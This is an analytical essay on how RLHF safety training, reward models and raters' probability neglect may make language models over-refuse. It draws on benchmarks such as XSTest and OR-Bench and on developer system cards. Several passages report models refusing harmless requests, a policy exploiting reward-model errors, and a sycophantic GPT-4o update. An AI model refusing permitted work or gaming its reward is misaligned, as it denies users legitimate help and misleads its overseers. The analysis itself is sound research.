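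This rule does not trade off benefit against risk, so a very useful answer to a tagged prompt gets no credit for being useful, even if its chance of causing harm is one in a million. The tags therefore matter a great deal. The risk categories for red-teaming included medical, financial and legal advice as well as terrorism and theft. Under Meta's guidelines, however, a good response was supposed to go beyond refusal by explaining the risks and then giving further information if possible.

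Meta also left out every comparison in which a rater had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer safer responses. Some of these choices were probably mistakes. But a rater who thought a harm was too unlikely to justify refusing would have made the same choice, and the filter would have removed that judgement too.

*Llama 2* describes safety as "inherently a long-tail problem", in which the difficulty comes from a small number of very specific cases. To test the effect of safety data, Meta trained six versions of the model on about 900,000 helpfulness examples each, and varied the safety data from none to all of about 100,000 examples. As the safety data increased, the worst-scoring responses gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed the same.

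That stable average did not reflect a rise in unnecessary refusals. On ordinary prompts, they rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight. On 210 harmless prompts that Meta had designed to look dangerous, they rose from 15% to 27%. One of these prompts asked for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas crack". In another case, the prompt told the model to play a woman who thinks pineapple on pizza is an "abomination" and invited her out for a slice. The version trained with half the safety data accepted, while the version trained with all of it declined and objected to the word "abomination".

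By this measure, then, the extra safety data did little damage on ordinary prompts. The measure counts only outright refusals, so it misses answers that hedge or lecture. It is also unclear how often real users write prompts like the 210 difficult ones. The chat model that refused to "kill" a Linux process was a Llama 2 model, according to Lambert and Calandra's *The Alignment Ceiling*. The same tradeoff appears in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026), which reports that safety fine-tuning can block over 95% of unsafe prompts on some benchmarks but also makes models refuse harmless ones.

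### Putting a limit on average harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, also separated helpfulness from safety, but had raters rank the responses to every prompt on both. They used the helpfulness rankings to train a reward model and the harmlessness rankings to train a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Raters agreed with one another more often on these separate questions (69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety) than on a single overall preference (61.7%).

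Raters also labelled each response as safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Taken literally, this standard makes a response unsafe if it carries even a tiny chance of harm. The cost model learned from both these labels and the rankings, and training set its zero point at the boundary between safe and unsafe responses.

Ideally, no response would ever have a cost above zero. But a model can produce an enormous number of responses, and Dai and colleagues couldn't guarantee this for all of them, so they limited the average cost instead. The policy maximises

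$$\text{average helpfulness score} - \lambda \times (\text{average cost} - d)$$

where *d* is the limit and λ is the price of harm. If the average cost is above the limit, λ goes up and the policy becomes more cautious. If it is below, λ comes down. When they tried fixed prices instead, high ones sacrificed helpfulness and low ones sacrificed safety, while moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable price.

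After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The prompts were chosen to test safety, and some came from red-teaming, so these figures don't measure how often the model would cause harm in ordinary use.

The average cost also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose it is −2 on ordinary prompts and +4 on red-team prompts, and the limit is zero. With 30% red-team prompts, the overall average is −0.2 and the policy meets the limit. With 40%, the average is +0.4, so λ goes up. The higher λ gives cost more weight on every prompt, including harmless ones that the cost model wrongly scores as dangerous. In real use, where red-team prompts might be 1 in 10,000, the average would be almost exactly −2. The data mix can therefore make this kind of policy more cautious even if it can tell the two kinds of prompt apart perfectly.

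From the second round onwards, researchers attacked the model and added prompts that exposed weaknesses missing from the original data. This is a good way to find failures, but it selects them by whether an attack worked, not by how often the failure would occur. A developer could also add prompts after a failure makes the news, and publicity would then influence what the model trains on, but the documented additions here came from the researchers' own attacks.

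Two papers adapt the method. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) keeps the limit on average cost but criticises the resources needed to train three models. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the adjustable penalty with a fixed one.

### Limiting the worst outputs instead

An average cost can meet a safety limit even when a rare output is disastrous. If 99 outputs each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which is below a limit of zero.

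One alternative is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages only the worst outcomes. In this example, the worst 1% of outputs have an average cost of 50, so the policy would fail. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 method that applies CVaR to RLHF by training the policy to improve its average score over the worst fraction of its responses to each prompt. Distributional preference learning instead looks for bad contexts for a single output.

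Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the policy's whole range of costs with that of the starting model. They line up the costs from lowest to highest and reward the policy for having a lower cost than the starting model at each rank. The developer decides how much each rank matters. Equal weights bring back something close to a limit on the average, and putting all the weight on the highest costs gives CVaR. They tested several versions on a small model with 3 billion parameters:

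| Training method | Responses judged safe |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| New method, equal weights | 92% |
| New method, weight on the worst outputs (CVaR) | 97% |

The CVaR version was less helpful than Safe RLHF, and its average cost was slightly higher even though its worst outputs improved. The 97% is less impressive because the cost model that guided training was also used to classify responses as safe. On a separate set of harmful prompts, an AI grader rated the CVaR version better in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF better in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. That difference is small for a method that gives up some helpfulness.

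These methods are designed to give rare disasters extra weight, which resembles probability weighting. If a developer averages over the worst 1% of outputs, a disaster with a 1 in 10,000 chance counts as if it had a 1 in 100 chance. This 100-fold distortion is larger than the 17-fold one on Tversky and Kahneman's curve. Unlike a rater who neglects probability, the method still responds to changes in probability below 1%, where halving a disaster's chance halves its weight. Above 1% it stops responding, so a disaster with a 10% chance counts no more than one with a 1% chance.

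A developer might have good reasons to want this much caution, but the method depends on the cost model to identify the worst outputs. If the cost model gives a harmless answer a very high cost because the answer resembles a vivid failure, the method treats it as one of the worst outputs and gives the mistake extra weight.

### How scores become refusals

The effect of such a mistake on the final policy depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty. For the basic objective, which subtracts the penalty from the average score, there is an exact formula for the best possible policy:

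$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is an output, *r* is its score, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the starting model. To find the new probabilities, we multiply each output's original probability by exp(*r*/β), then rescale the results to add up to 1.

The formula follows from a simple argument. The objective is the average over outputs of

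$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

At the best policy, this quantity must be the same for every output. If it were higher for one output than another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would improve the policy. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π gives the formula.

Suppose the starting model complies with a harmless request 90% of the time and otherwise refuses. Complying scores 1 point more than refusing, and β is 0.5. The odds of complying start at 9 to 1. Training multiplies them by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4, which gives 66.5 to 1. The policy now complies about 98.5% of the time.

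If the reward model wrongly takes 3 points off the compliant answer because the request resembles a vivid failure, complying scores 2 points less than refusing. Training then multiplies the odds of complying by exp(−2/0.5), or about 0.018. The odds fall to 0.16 to 1, so the policy complies only about 14% of the time. An error of 2.1 points is enough to bring compliance down to 50%.

A smaller β makes this mistake far more damaging while adding little when the score is right:

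| β | Compliance with the correct score | Compliance with the 3-point error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.7% | 76.8% |
| 1 | 96.1% | 54.9% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 14.2% |
| 0.25 | 99.8% | 0.3% |

The formula applies to each prompt separately and doesn't include the share of safety prompts. Oversampling those prompts affects the result indirectly, by making the reward model score harmless requests incorrectly. In Safe RLHF, it can also increase the penalty for harm on every prompt.

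Real training doesn't usually get as far as the formula suggests. Meta set β at 0.01 or 0.005 for Llama 2, depending on the size of the model, and Bai and colleagues used 0.001. At a β of 0.01, an error of 0.1 points would eventually multiply the odds by about 22,000. But Meta stopped after 200 to 400 rounds, using tests on separate prompts to decide when. Bai and colleagues thought their penalty probably had very little effect during most of training and might have been unnecessary. When the developer stops can therefore matter more than β. The table illustrates how sensitive a policy is to errors and doesn't predict what any particular model will do.

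### Why reward-model errors grow during training

Each point of error in an output's score multiplies the odds that the policy will produce it. If two refusals are equally good and the reward model overrates one by 1 point, the policy's odds of using that one over the other are multiplied by 7.4 when β is 0.5. Some scores are too high and others too low, but these errors don't cancel out, because training moves the policy towards the overrated outputs.

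Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy to maximize its score from one reward model and used the other to check its progress. The two models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the other one did, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors in the model it was trained on. Larger reward models were more robust to this.

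Bai and colleagues recognise that a test like this can't detect an error that both reward models share. If most raters neglect probability, both halves of the data will contain the same bias. The two reward models could then agree perfectly while the policy became more and more cautious.

Lambert and Calandra argue that errors of this kind help explain needless refusals. They say reward models give too much credit to phrases that don't help the user, such as safety warnings, and training then exploits this. They also point out that reward models learn from a closed set of comparisons that doesn't match what real users ask. Their explanation is plausible, but their position paper doesn't test how much of the problem it accounts for.

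Developers can correct some of these errors by collecting new comparisons from the latest policy, as Meta did before each new round of tuning for Llama 2. Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly every week and gathered 22,000 new comparisons this way, all about helpfulness. Training on this data could correct the reward model where it had overrated helpful answers, but the data included no red-team comparisons, which might have done the same for refusals.

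*Catastrophic Goodhart* examines when the KL penalty can protect against reward errors. If very large errors are extremely rare, a developer can weaken the penalty and still get a much more useful policy. If they are common enough to give the error distribution a heavy tail, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high score without being more useful than the starting model. Tests on open reward models found no sign of a heavy tail. This is reassuring about extreme errors, but the error in the compliance example is only 3 points and could affect every request that contains an alarming word.

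Bai and colleagues also suggest that it may be better to penalise bad behaviour more heavily than the reward model's score implies, to improve the worst outputs, though they did not try it. A heavier penalty would make harmful answers rarer where the reward model is right about the danger, but it would also magnify the model's mistakes. In the example above, doubling the mistaken 3-point penalty would cut compliance with the harmless request from 14% to 0.04%.

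## Evidence that trained models are too cautious about unlikely harms

If training gives rare, vivid failures too much weight, the model should be more cautious than the risks justify. It might refuse harmless requests, refuse dangerous-sounding ones no matter how unlikely the harm is, or avoid risk even where safety is not at stake. Researchers have found examples of all three behaviors, but showing that raters caused them is much harder.

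### Refusing harmless requests

The best-known early test of over-refusal is XSTest, which Paul Röttger, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2023. It contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as questions about where to buy a can of coke, violent events in history, or the private details of fictional characters. It also contains 200 unsafe prompts, such as a request for a gram of coke, so a model can't do well just by answering everything.

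Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe prompts outright and partly refused another 22%. Much of this came from Meta's default system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. When the researchers removed it, the model refused only 14% outright. GPT-4 refused about 6%.

Probability neglect explains few of these refusals. Nobody can do much harm with directions to a can of cola, so a rater who understood the question would have no reason to imagine an unlikely disaster. Röttger and colleagues thought that models had become too sensitive to particular words, which would also explain the refusal to "kill" a Linux process.

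OR-Bench, a 2024 benchmark by Justin Cui and colleagues, tests whether models refuse safe requests that sound harmful. They had a language model rewrite harmful requests into about 80,000 safe ones that still sounded alarming, and AI graders removed any that seemed unsafe. On a subset of about 1,000 hard prompts, Claude 3 Opus refused about 91% and GPT-4o about 7%. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones was nearly 0.9, so models that refused more toxic prompts usually refused more safe ones too.

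Cui and colleagues chose the hard prompts because several leading models had refused them, so a rate of 91% is weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. A softened version of a harmful request may also still carry some risk. If so, refusing could be a reasonable response to a small chance of harm, but the benchmark would still count it as a mistake.

Over-refusal is much rarer in the models of late 2026, at least on the developers' own tests. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is a developer's account of how it tested a model) that the model refused none of 300 harmless prompts about elections. It also refused 2.1% of political prompts, compared with 5.1% for Mythos 5. For coding agents, Anthropic used 61 malicious requests and 61 that were sensitive but permitted, such as testing a website for weaknesses, and ran each one ten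 times:

| Claude model | Helped with permitted requests | Refused malicious requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 90.7% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Mythos 5 | 99.0% | 90.7% |
| Opus 5 | 99.7% | 83.6% |

Some of the old tradeoff remains, since the model that helped most often also refused the fewest malicious requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the same combination in Claude Opus 5.5. Conversely, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more permitted ones.

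A model can refuse fewer harmless requests without complying with more harmful ones. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 refused the same share of malicious requests, but Sonnet 5 failed to help with three times as many permitted ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless ones. These results fit the earlier finding by Bai and colleagues that larger models are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

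These results are encouraging, but each developer chose its own prompts, so they can't be compared directly with the XSTest or OR-Bench rates. A model that refuses none of 300 prompts could also still refuse up to about 1% of similar ones. Refusal rates also don't count partial answers. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 for a scene in a novel where someone makes a deceptive phone call about polling locations, the model wrote about the situation but left out the script of the call, because the script would work just as well outside the novel. Whether that is good judgement or excessive caution depends on how likely someone is to use the script, which the test doesn't measure.

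### Safeguards around the model

Users can also get refusals that the model did not produce. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, has additional classifiers that check for dangerous cybersecurity and biology content. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, an older model can answer instead.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that it had deliberately made these safeguards conservative, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate was far higher for some subjects. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to the older model on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that nearly 100% of biology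 and cybersecurity questions led to refusals.

By contrast, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for the same model on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. Those results don't reflect most of the caution that a biologist encountered in June.

In August, Anthropic revised its written rules on which biology content to allow, described the harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on data based on the new rules. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this cut blocks by about 85%, although Fable still wouldn't help with dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

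Anthropic may have decided to accept slightly more risk in return for much more useful answers, so 85% of the original blocks were not necessarily mistakes. The original setting could also have been right by expected value. If a useful answer is worth 1 unit and helping someone build a biological weapon does 100 million units of harm, refusing is correct whenever the chance of that outcome is above 1 in 100 million. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance is above or below that for a given question about viruses.

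Anthropic chose this caution, wrote it down and later reduced it, so it didn't come from raters recoiling at particular outputs. The company has deliberately kept some of it. Opus 5.5 launched in September with what Anthropic called a temporarily wider safety margin in cybersecurity, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong safeguards on the November version of Fable too.

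### Whether refusals follow likelihood

Over-refusal tests use prompts that are supposed to be safe, so they can't show how a model responds as harm becomes more or less likely. Testing that requires harmful requests that differ in how likely the harm is but not in how severe it is. In *Expected Harm*, Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026) tried to compare such requests.

The researchers defined likelihood as the chance that the user carries out the harm after getting the response. They couldn't observe that chance, so they estimated how hard each harm is to carry out and assumed that harder harms are less likely. Their estimate of difficulty considered the expertise, equipment and time required, and whether the steps are legal. An AI model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the requests for severity and difficulty, and people checked a sample of the difficulty scores.

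The requests came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of prompts that its makers think a model might need to refuse. At severity 3, the tested model complied at these rates:

| Difficulty of carrying out the harm | Share of requests the model fulfilled |
|---|---|
| 0 (easiest) | 34.4% |
| 1 | 6.9% |
| 2 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 0.7% |
| 5 (hardest) | 0.0% |

The model refused the hardest and presumably least likely harms most often. If it had ignored likelihood, compliance would have been about the same at every difficulty level. Compliance also fell as difficulty rose at severities 1, 2 and 4, but followed no clear pattern at severity 0. Severity also had a large effect. The highest compliance rate at any difficulty was 92.1% for severity 0 and 2.0% for severity 5.

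Chen and colleagues call this inverse risk calibration. We would expect roughly this result if training had taught the model to react to how frightening a harm is, since the most frightening harms, such as a homemade nuclear device, are often the hardest to bring about. But there are several other possible explanations.

Refusing an easy request may not prevent much harm. Suppose 10,000 people ask for help with something harmful but easy, and 100 of them go on to do it. If 99 of those would have managed without the model, refusing prevents one case. Now suppose 10,000 people ask about something difficult and only two succeed, both of whom needed the model's help. Refusing prevents two cases, even though the harm was 50 times less likely. A model that refused the difficult request more readily would be right, but it would score as badly calibrated on Chen and colleagues' measure.

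The severity scores are also coarse. A harm that takes a laboratory and years of training is probably worse, on average, than one that takes no effort, even if both score a 3. Most of the drop in compliance happens between difficulty 0 and 1. Some of the easiest requests may ask for an output that is harmful in itself, such as an insulting message, or for medical or legal advice, which SORRY-Bench also includes. Developers often allow a model to give such advice, so a model that gives it hasn't necessarily failed to notice a danger.

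The measurement also has problems. The tested model is gpt-oss-120b in the paper's text but the smaller gpt-oss-20b in the caption under the results. If the text is right, the same model both scored the requests and responded to them. The same features of a request could then have led the model both to give it a high score and to refuse it.

Some combinations of severity and difficulty must also rest on very few prompts. The benchmark has 440 prompts, with an average severity of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 0.61, so at most about 45 can have a severity of 4 or more. One of the rates at severity 4 is 0.3%, which requires nearly 300 responses, so the researchers must have counted several responses to each prompt or to reworded versions of it. These are weaker evidence than the same number of responses to independent prompts.

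Chen and colleagues then looked for an explanation inside a different model, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. They averaged the model's internal activity over harmful requests and over safe ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a signal of refusal. From the middle layers on, this signal told the two kinds of request apart with more than 92% accuracy. They then checked how often requests at each level of severity and difficulty set it off. In the last layer, the results were roughly as follows:

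| Level | Requests at this severity | Requests at this difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 65% |
| 2 | 42% | 44% |
| 3 | 82% | 43% |
| 4 | 74% | 57% |
| 5 | 80% | 81% |

The signal mostly rises with severity but follows a U shape for difficulty. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has no distinguishable internal representation of difficulty, but their test doesn't establish this because they looked only for signs of refusal. The model might represent difficulty without that affecting whether it refuses, just as a rater might know that a harm is unlikely and refuse anyway.

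The U shape also doesn't match the behaviour of the first model, which was most willing to fulfil the easiest requests. Each difficulty level mixed requests of different severities, so the high figure at level 5 may only reflect worse harms. The safest conclusion from the study is that refusals depend heavily on severity, and that nobody has yet found that they fall as harm becomes less likely.

### Cautious investors

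A model that has learned to avoid unlikely harms might also become cautious about ordinary risks. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, asked 30 models whether they were risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving. They also asked how much of $10 each model would invest in an asset that was equally likely to double the money or lose it. The answers varied widely but leaned towards risk aversion, and models that described themselves as risk-loving invested more.

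The researchers then fine-tuned a small open model, Mistral 7B, on data meant to make it harmless, helpful or honest. The original model usually described itself as risk-neutral. After training on all three kinds of data together, it gave risk-averse answers 98% of the time and invested less. It also moved money from a fund that tracks the US stock market to government bonds. Telling it to be risk-loving did not easily reverse the change.

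Each version of the model also predicted from companies' earnings calls whether investment would rise. The original model's average score was 0.124. Training on harmlessness data alone lowered this to 0.050, and training on all three kinds of data lowered it to 0.001. After training on all three, the scores no longer predicted what the companies went on to invest, so the model seems to have lost forecasting ability. But training on only one kind of data lowered the forecasts and made them more accurate, which suggests that the original forecasts were too optimistic.

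The experiment shows that training for good behaviour can have side effects on risk-taking, but it is weak evidence of probability neglect. The $10 gamble neither makes nor loses money on average, so a model doesn't reduce its expected return by investing nothing. A 50% chance also isn't small, and Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses gives it a weight of about 45%, so overweighting unlikely losses can't explain why the model became cautious. Training on helpfulness or honesty alone also lowered the forecasts, although neither has much to do with fear of harm. This part of the study used one model with 7 billion parameters, so it is hard to know whether larger models would change in the same way.

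### Preferring to do nothing

Refusing is a way of doing nothing, and people often judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. Psychologists call this omission bias. In a 1990 study by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron, participants imagined a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that could also kill some. Many said they would refuse the vaccine even when it would kill fewer children than the disease.

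Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested language models for this bias in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, published in PNAS in 2025. They gave 22 realistic dilemmas to several leading models of the time and to 285 people chosen to represent the US population. In some of the dilemmas, an action would break a moral rule but do more good than harm. The models endorsed inaction more often than the people did.

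A second study, with 474 people, replicated this and also found that most of the models, unlike the people, tended to answer "no" whatever the question. Their advice could therefore reverse when the researchers asked whether to refrain from an action instead of whether to take it. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

Because the models tend to say "no", a cautious answer isn't always a judgement about risk. But by varying the wording, the researchers separated this habit from omission bias and found that the models had both. The models were also more altruistic than people when a dilemma set self-interest against the common good. So they may have learned to give answers that sound morally safe, which is different from giving too much weight to unlikely disasters.

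Omission bias could make a model refuse too often even if its probability estimates were all correct. In the painkiller example, the preference should change from refusing to answering when the chance of an overdose falls below 1 in 10,000. If a model weights harm caused by its answers ten times as heavily as harm it fails to prevent, that threshold drops to 1 in 100,000. The model would refuse too often when the risk was between those two values but would answer when it was lower, whereas a model that neglected probability would still refuse.

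Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 with and without the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that the fine-tuning was the likely cause of the biases. This is the most direct evidence that something in the later stages of training makes models more cautious than people. However, Meta's fine-tuning combined example answers, human comparisons and safety data, and the study doesn't show which of them was responsible. The comparison is also imperfect because a model without fine-tuning continues a text instead of answering a question, so its "yes" or "no" may not mean the same thing as a chatbot's.

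### Whether raters are to blame

Written rules are the best-documented alternative explanation for this caution. Removing the system prompt cut Llama 2's outright refusals on XSTest by more than half without changing what the model had learned from raters, and rewriting the rules for Fable's biology classifier removed most of its blocks. The gap between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o on OR-Bench is also more likely to come from differences in the companies' instructions and data than from differences in their raters, since people who rate outputs for two American companies are unlikely to differ so much in how they react to frightening outcomes.

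Rules can also make caution depend on how likely harm is. On its chat website, Anthropic tells Claude not to give exact numbers about food and diet to someone who seems to have an eating disorder. A calorie count is harmless to most people who ask for it, and the rule applies only to those who seem to be at greater risk. But the people who write rules can also neglect probability, so a refusal caused by a rule may or may not be justified.

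The choice of training prompts could produce similar behaviour. Chen and colleagues compared how difficult the harms were in four safety benchmarks and in harmful prompts from two large collections of real conversations. The average difficulty was 1.35 in one collection and 1.13 in the other, and the benchmark averages were about 1.5 times higher overall. If developers train on prompts like those in the benchmarks, their models get more training in refusing elaborate plots than in refusing the simple harms that people actually ask about. As with the oversampled safety data discussed earlier, this would happen even if every rater judged likelihood perfectly. SORRY-Bench averaged 1.5, only slightly above the real conversations, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

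Models might also learn to misjudge risk before any rater sees their outputs, from the human writing used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* with two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each model on the instructions and answers its own developers had used and, separately, on those used for the other model. They ran each combination three times with different random settings.

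Then they measured 32 cognitive biases in every version. For each bias, they compared a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer to a question that included something meant to trigger the bias, such as an irrelevant number. Models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have similar results if the biases came from the fine-tuning data, whereas models that started from the same pretrained model should have similar results if the biases came from pretraining.

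The results fit pretraining better than fine-tuning as the explanation. On a scale where 1 means tight, well-separated groups and 0 means heavily overlapping ones, grouping the models by pretrained model scored 0.104. Grouping them by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, and grouping them at random scored 0.014. Even the highest score is low, so the groups overlapped a lot. But the researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

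Of the biases the researchers tested, the closest to probability neglect is the certainty effect, the tendency to give extra weight to an outcome because it is certain. After the original fine-tuning, T5's score for this bias rose from 0.09 to 0.17, while OLMo's fell from 0.00 to −0.13. When the researchers swapped the datasets, most versions of each model kept their earlier direction.

This finding and that of Cheung and colleagues, who traced omission bias to fine-tuning, can both be right, although they seem to conflict. If fine-tuning on any dataset added 0.2 to every model's omission bias, the differences between models would stay the same, so a method that groups models by those differences couldn't detect the change. An earlier study by Itzhak and other colleagues, published in 2024, found stronger biases in models after instruction tuning. Pretraining may therefore determine much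 of how one model's biases differ from another's, while fine-tuning strengthens some biases in all of them.

Neither study isolates the effect of human raters. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned their models on example answers, and used no preference comparisons or reward models. The fall in over-refusal between 2023 and 2026 shows that developers can correct excessive caution. It doesn't show how much raters contributed to that caution, because developers also changed their rules, data and models in those years, and gave more of the rating to AI graders. Human approval doesn't always make a model more cautious, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

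If a model stayed just as cautious after its developer replaced the raters' judgements with ones that took likelihood into account, that would be the strongest evidence that the raters did not cause its caution. A fair test would use the same pretrained model, prompts and written rules both times, so that only the ratings differed. No published study of over-refusal, risk aversion or omission bias appears to have made this comparison.

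## Why rare failures can also get too little weight

In a service that handles a billion conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations happens about 1,000 times a day. A rater looks at one output, but the rating helps train a policy that will answer similar requests many times. A rater who treats an unlikely harm as certain may therefore overestimate the risk from that output but be nearly right that the policy will cause the harm at some point.

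Suppose the painkiller answer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an overdose each time someone receives it. A single reader will almost certainly be fine. If a million people get the answer, the chance of at least one overdose is 99.995%, and the expected number is 10.

### What scale changes

Researchers often use this arithmetic to argue for extra caution. For example, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, write that even a one-in-a-million failure poses a large risk when users send billions of queries. They are right about the total harm, but the benefits grow too. If a useful answer is again worth 1 unit and an overdose costs 10,000, the totals are:

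| People who get the answer | Expected overdoses | Expected harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 million | 10 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 100 million | 1 billion |

The harm is a tenth of the benefit in every row, so if answering one person is right, answering a billion is right too. Anyone who considers the alarming figure of ten thousand overdoses without the billion useful answers is making much the same mistake as a rater who pictures one overdose and ignores its likelihood.

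Scale does affect which safeguards are worth building. Suppose a safeguard costs 50,000 units to build and prevents every one of these overdoses. It would prevent 10,000 units of harm with 100,000 users and 100,000 units with a million users, so it is worth building only at the larger scale.

The ratio of harm to benefit also changes with scale in three situations. The first is when a failure is irreversible and ends the benefits as well. If each use carries a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that permanently closes the service, a developer who plans 10,000 uses can expect to complete about 9,950 of them. One who plans a billion can expect to complete about a million, or 0.1% of the plan. An overdose is irreversible for the person who takes it, but it isn't this kind of failure because other people can still get useful answers.

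Failures can also be correlated. Every copy of a model shares the same flaws, so a bad update can cause many failures at once. Suppose an update leads to 1,000 overdoses. Each causes 1,000 units of harm if treated promptly and 10,000 if not, and local hospitals can treat 50 a day. The total harm is 1 million units if the overdoses are spread evenly over a year, but 9.55 million if they all happen on the same day.

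Finally, a limit on harm may stay fixed while use grows. If a regulator allows 10 serious incidents a year, the highest acceptable rate is 1 in 100,000 for a service with a million uses a year and 1 in 100 million for one with a billion. A rater who seems absurdly strict when judged by expected value could be applying the right standard for the larger service. Whether the limit should stay at 10 is debatable, though, because the larger service also does 1,000 times as much good.

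Most wrong or unhelpful answers don't meet any of these conditions, but help with a biological weapon might, because an outbreak could do permanent damage and overwhelm hospitals.

### Failures that nobody sees

Whatever weight a rare failure deserves, ordinary rating may give it none. If a model fails once in a million outputs, the chance that a sample of 10,000 contains no failures is

$$(1 - 0.000001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99$$

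If a failure occurs in an average of one in a million outputs, a developer would need about 3 million outputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At a dollar for each comparison of two outputs, comparing them all would cost $1.5 million and yield about three examples of the failure.

A sample with no failures also provides little information about the true rate. Finding no failures in 10,000 outputs is consistent with any rate up to about 3 in 10,000, 300 times the real rate in this example. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when the probability of a failure is much less than 1 divided by the number of samples, the observed rate is nearly always zero. Sampling then can't distinguish a chance of 1 in 10 billion from one 10 billion times smaller.

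People who learn about risks from experience tend to underweight rare events because many of them never see one. Pooling the work of many raters helps when there are 20 wrong doses to find, but not when the expected number is 0.01.

The same problem arises later, when the developer trains the policy against the reward model. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues explain that training directly reduces the probability of a bad output only if the policy produces it. Otherwise, the probability falls only if other outputs become more likely or the policy learns to avoid something similar. As the policy improves, it produces fewer bad outputs, so training corrects the remaining ones less often.

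They demonstrated this with a very small model that completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens. With so few possible outputs, they could calculate the exact probability that the model would produce a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard training reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all.

They then trained a second model to find outputs that scored badly but that the policy might still produce, and used those outputs to correct the policy. The probability of a bad output kept falling to a much lower level, while the average score barely fell. The method also improved the tradeoff between average performance and bad outputs in models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. But those tests counted an output as bad only if the reward model gave it a very low score, so the method can't find harmful outputs that the reward model scores higher.

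### Estimating a rate too low to observe

Researchers have developed several ways to estimate the probability of a failure without waiting for it to happen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them. A prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth try, so each prompt has its own probability of getting a harmful answer. Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. The researchers measure these probabilities on a small set of prompts and forecast how high they will go in a much larger set.

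The forecast uses a pattern from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and other extremes. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that separates the riskiest 1 in *n* prompts from the rest. For large *n*,

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where *C* and *k* are constants fitted to the ten riskiest prompts in the small set. Suppose *Q* is one in a million (10<sup>−6</sup>) for the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts and 1 in 10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>) for the riskiest 1 in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third. It should shrink by a third again with each tenfold increase in *n*, to −2.67 and then −1.78. For the riskiest 1 in 100,000 prompts, then, the forecast is about 1 in 60.

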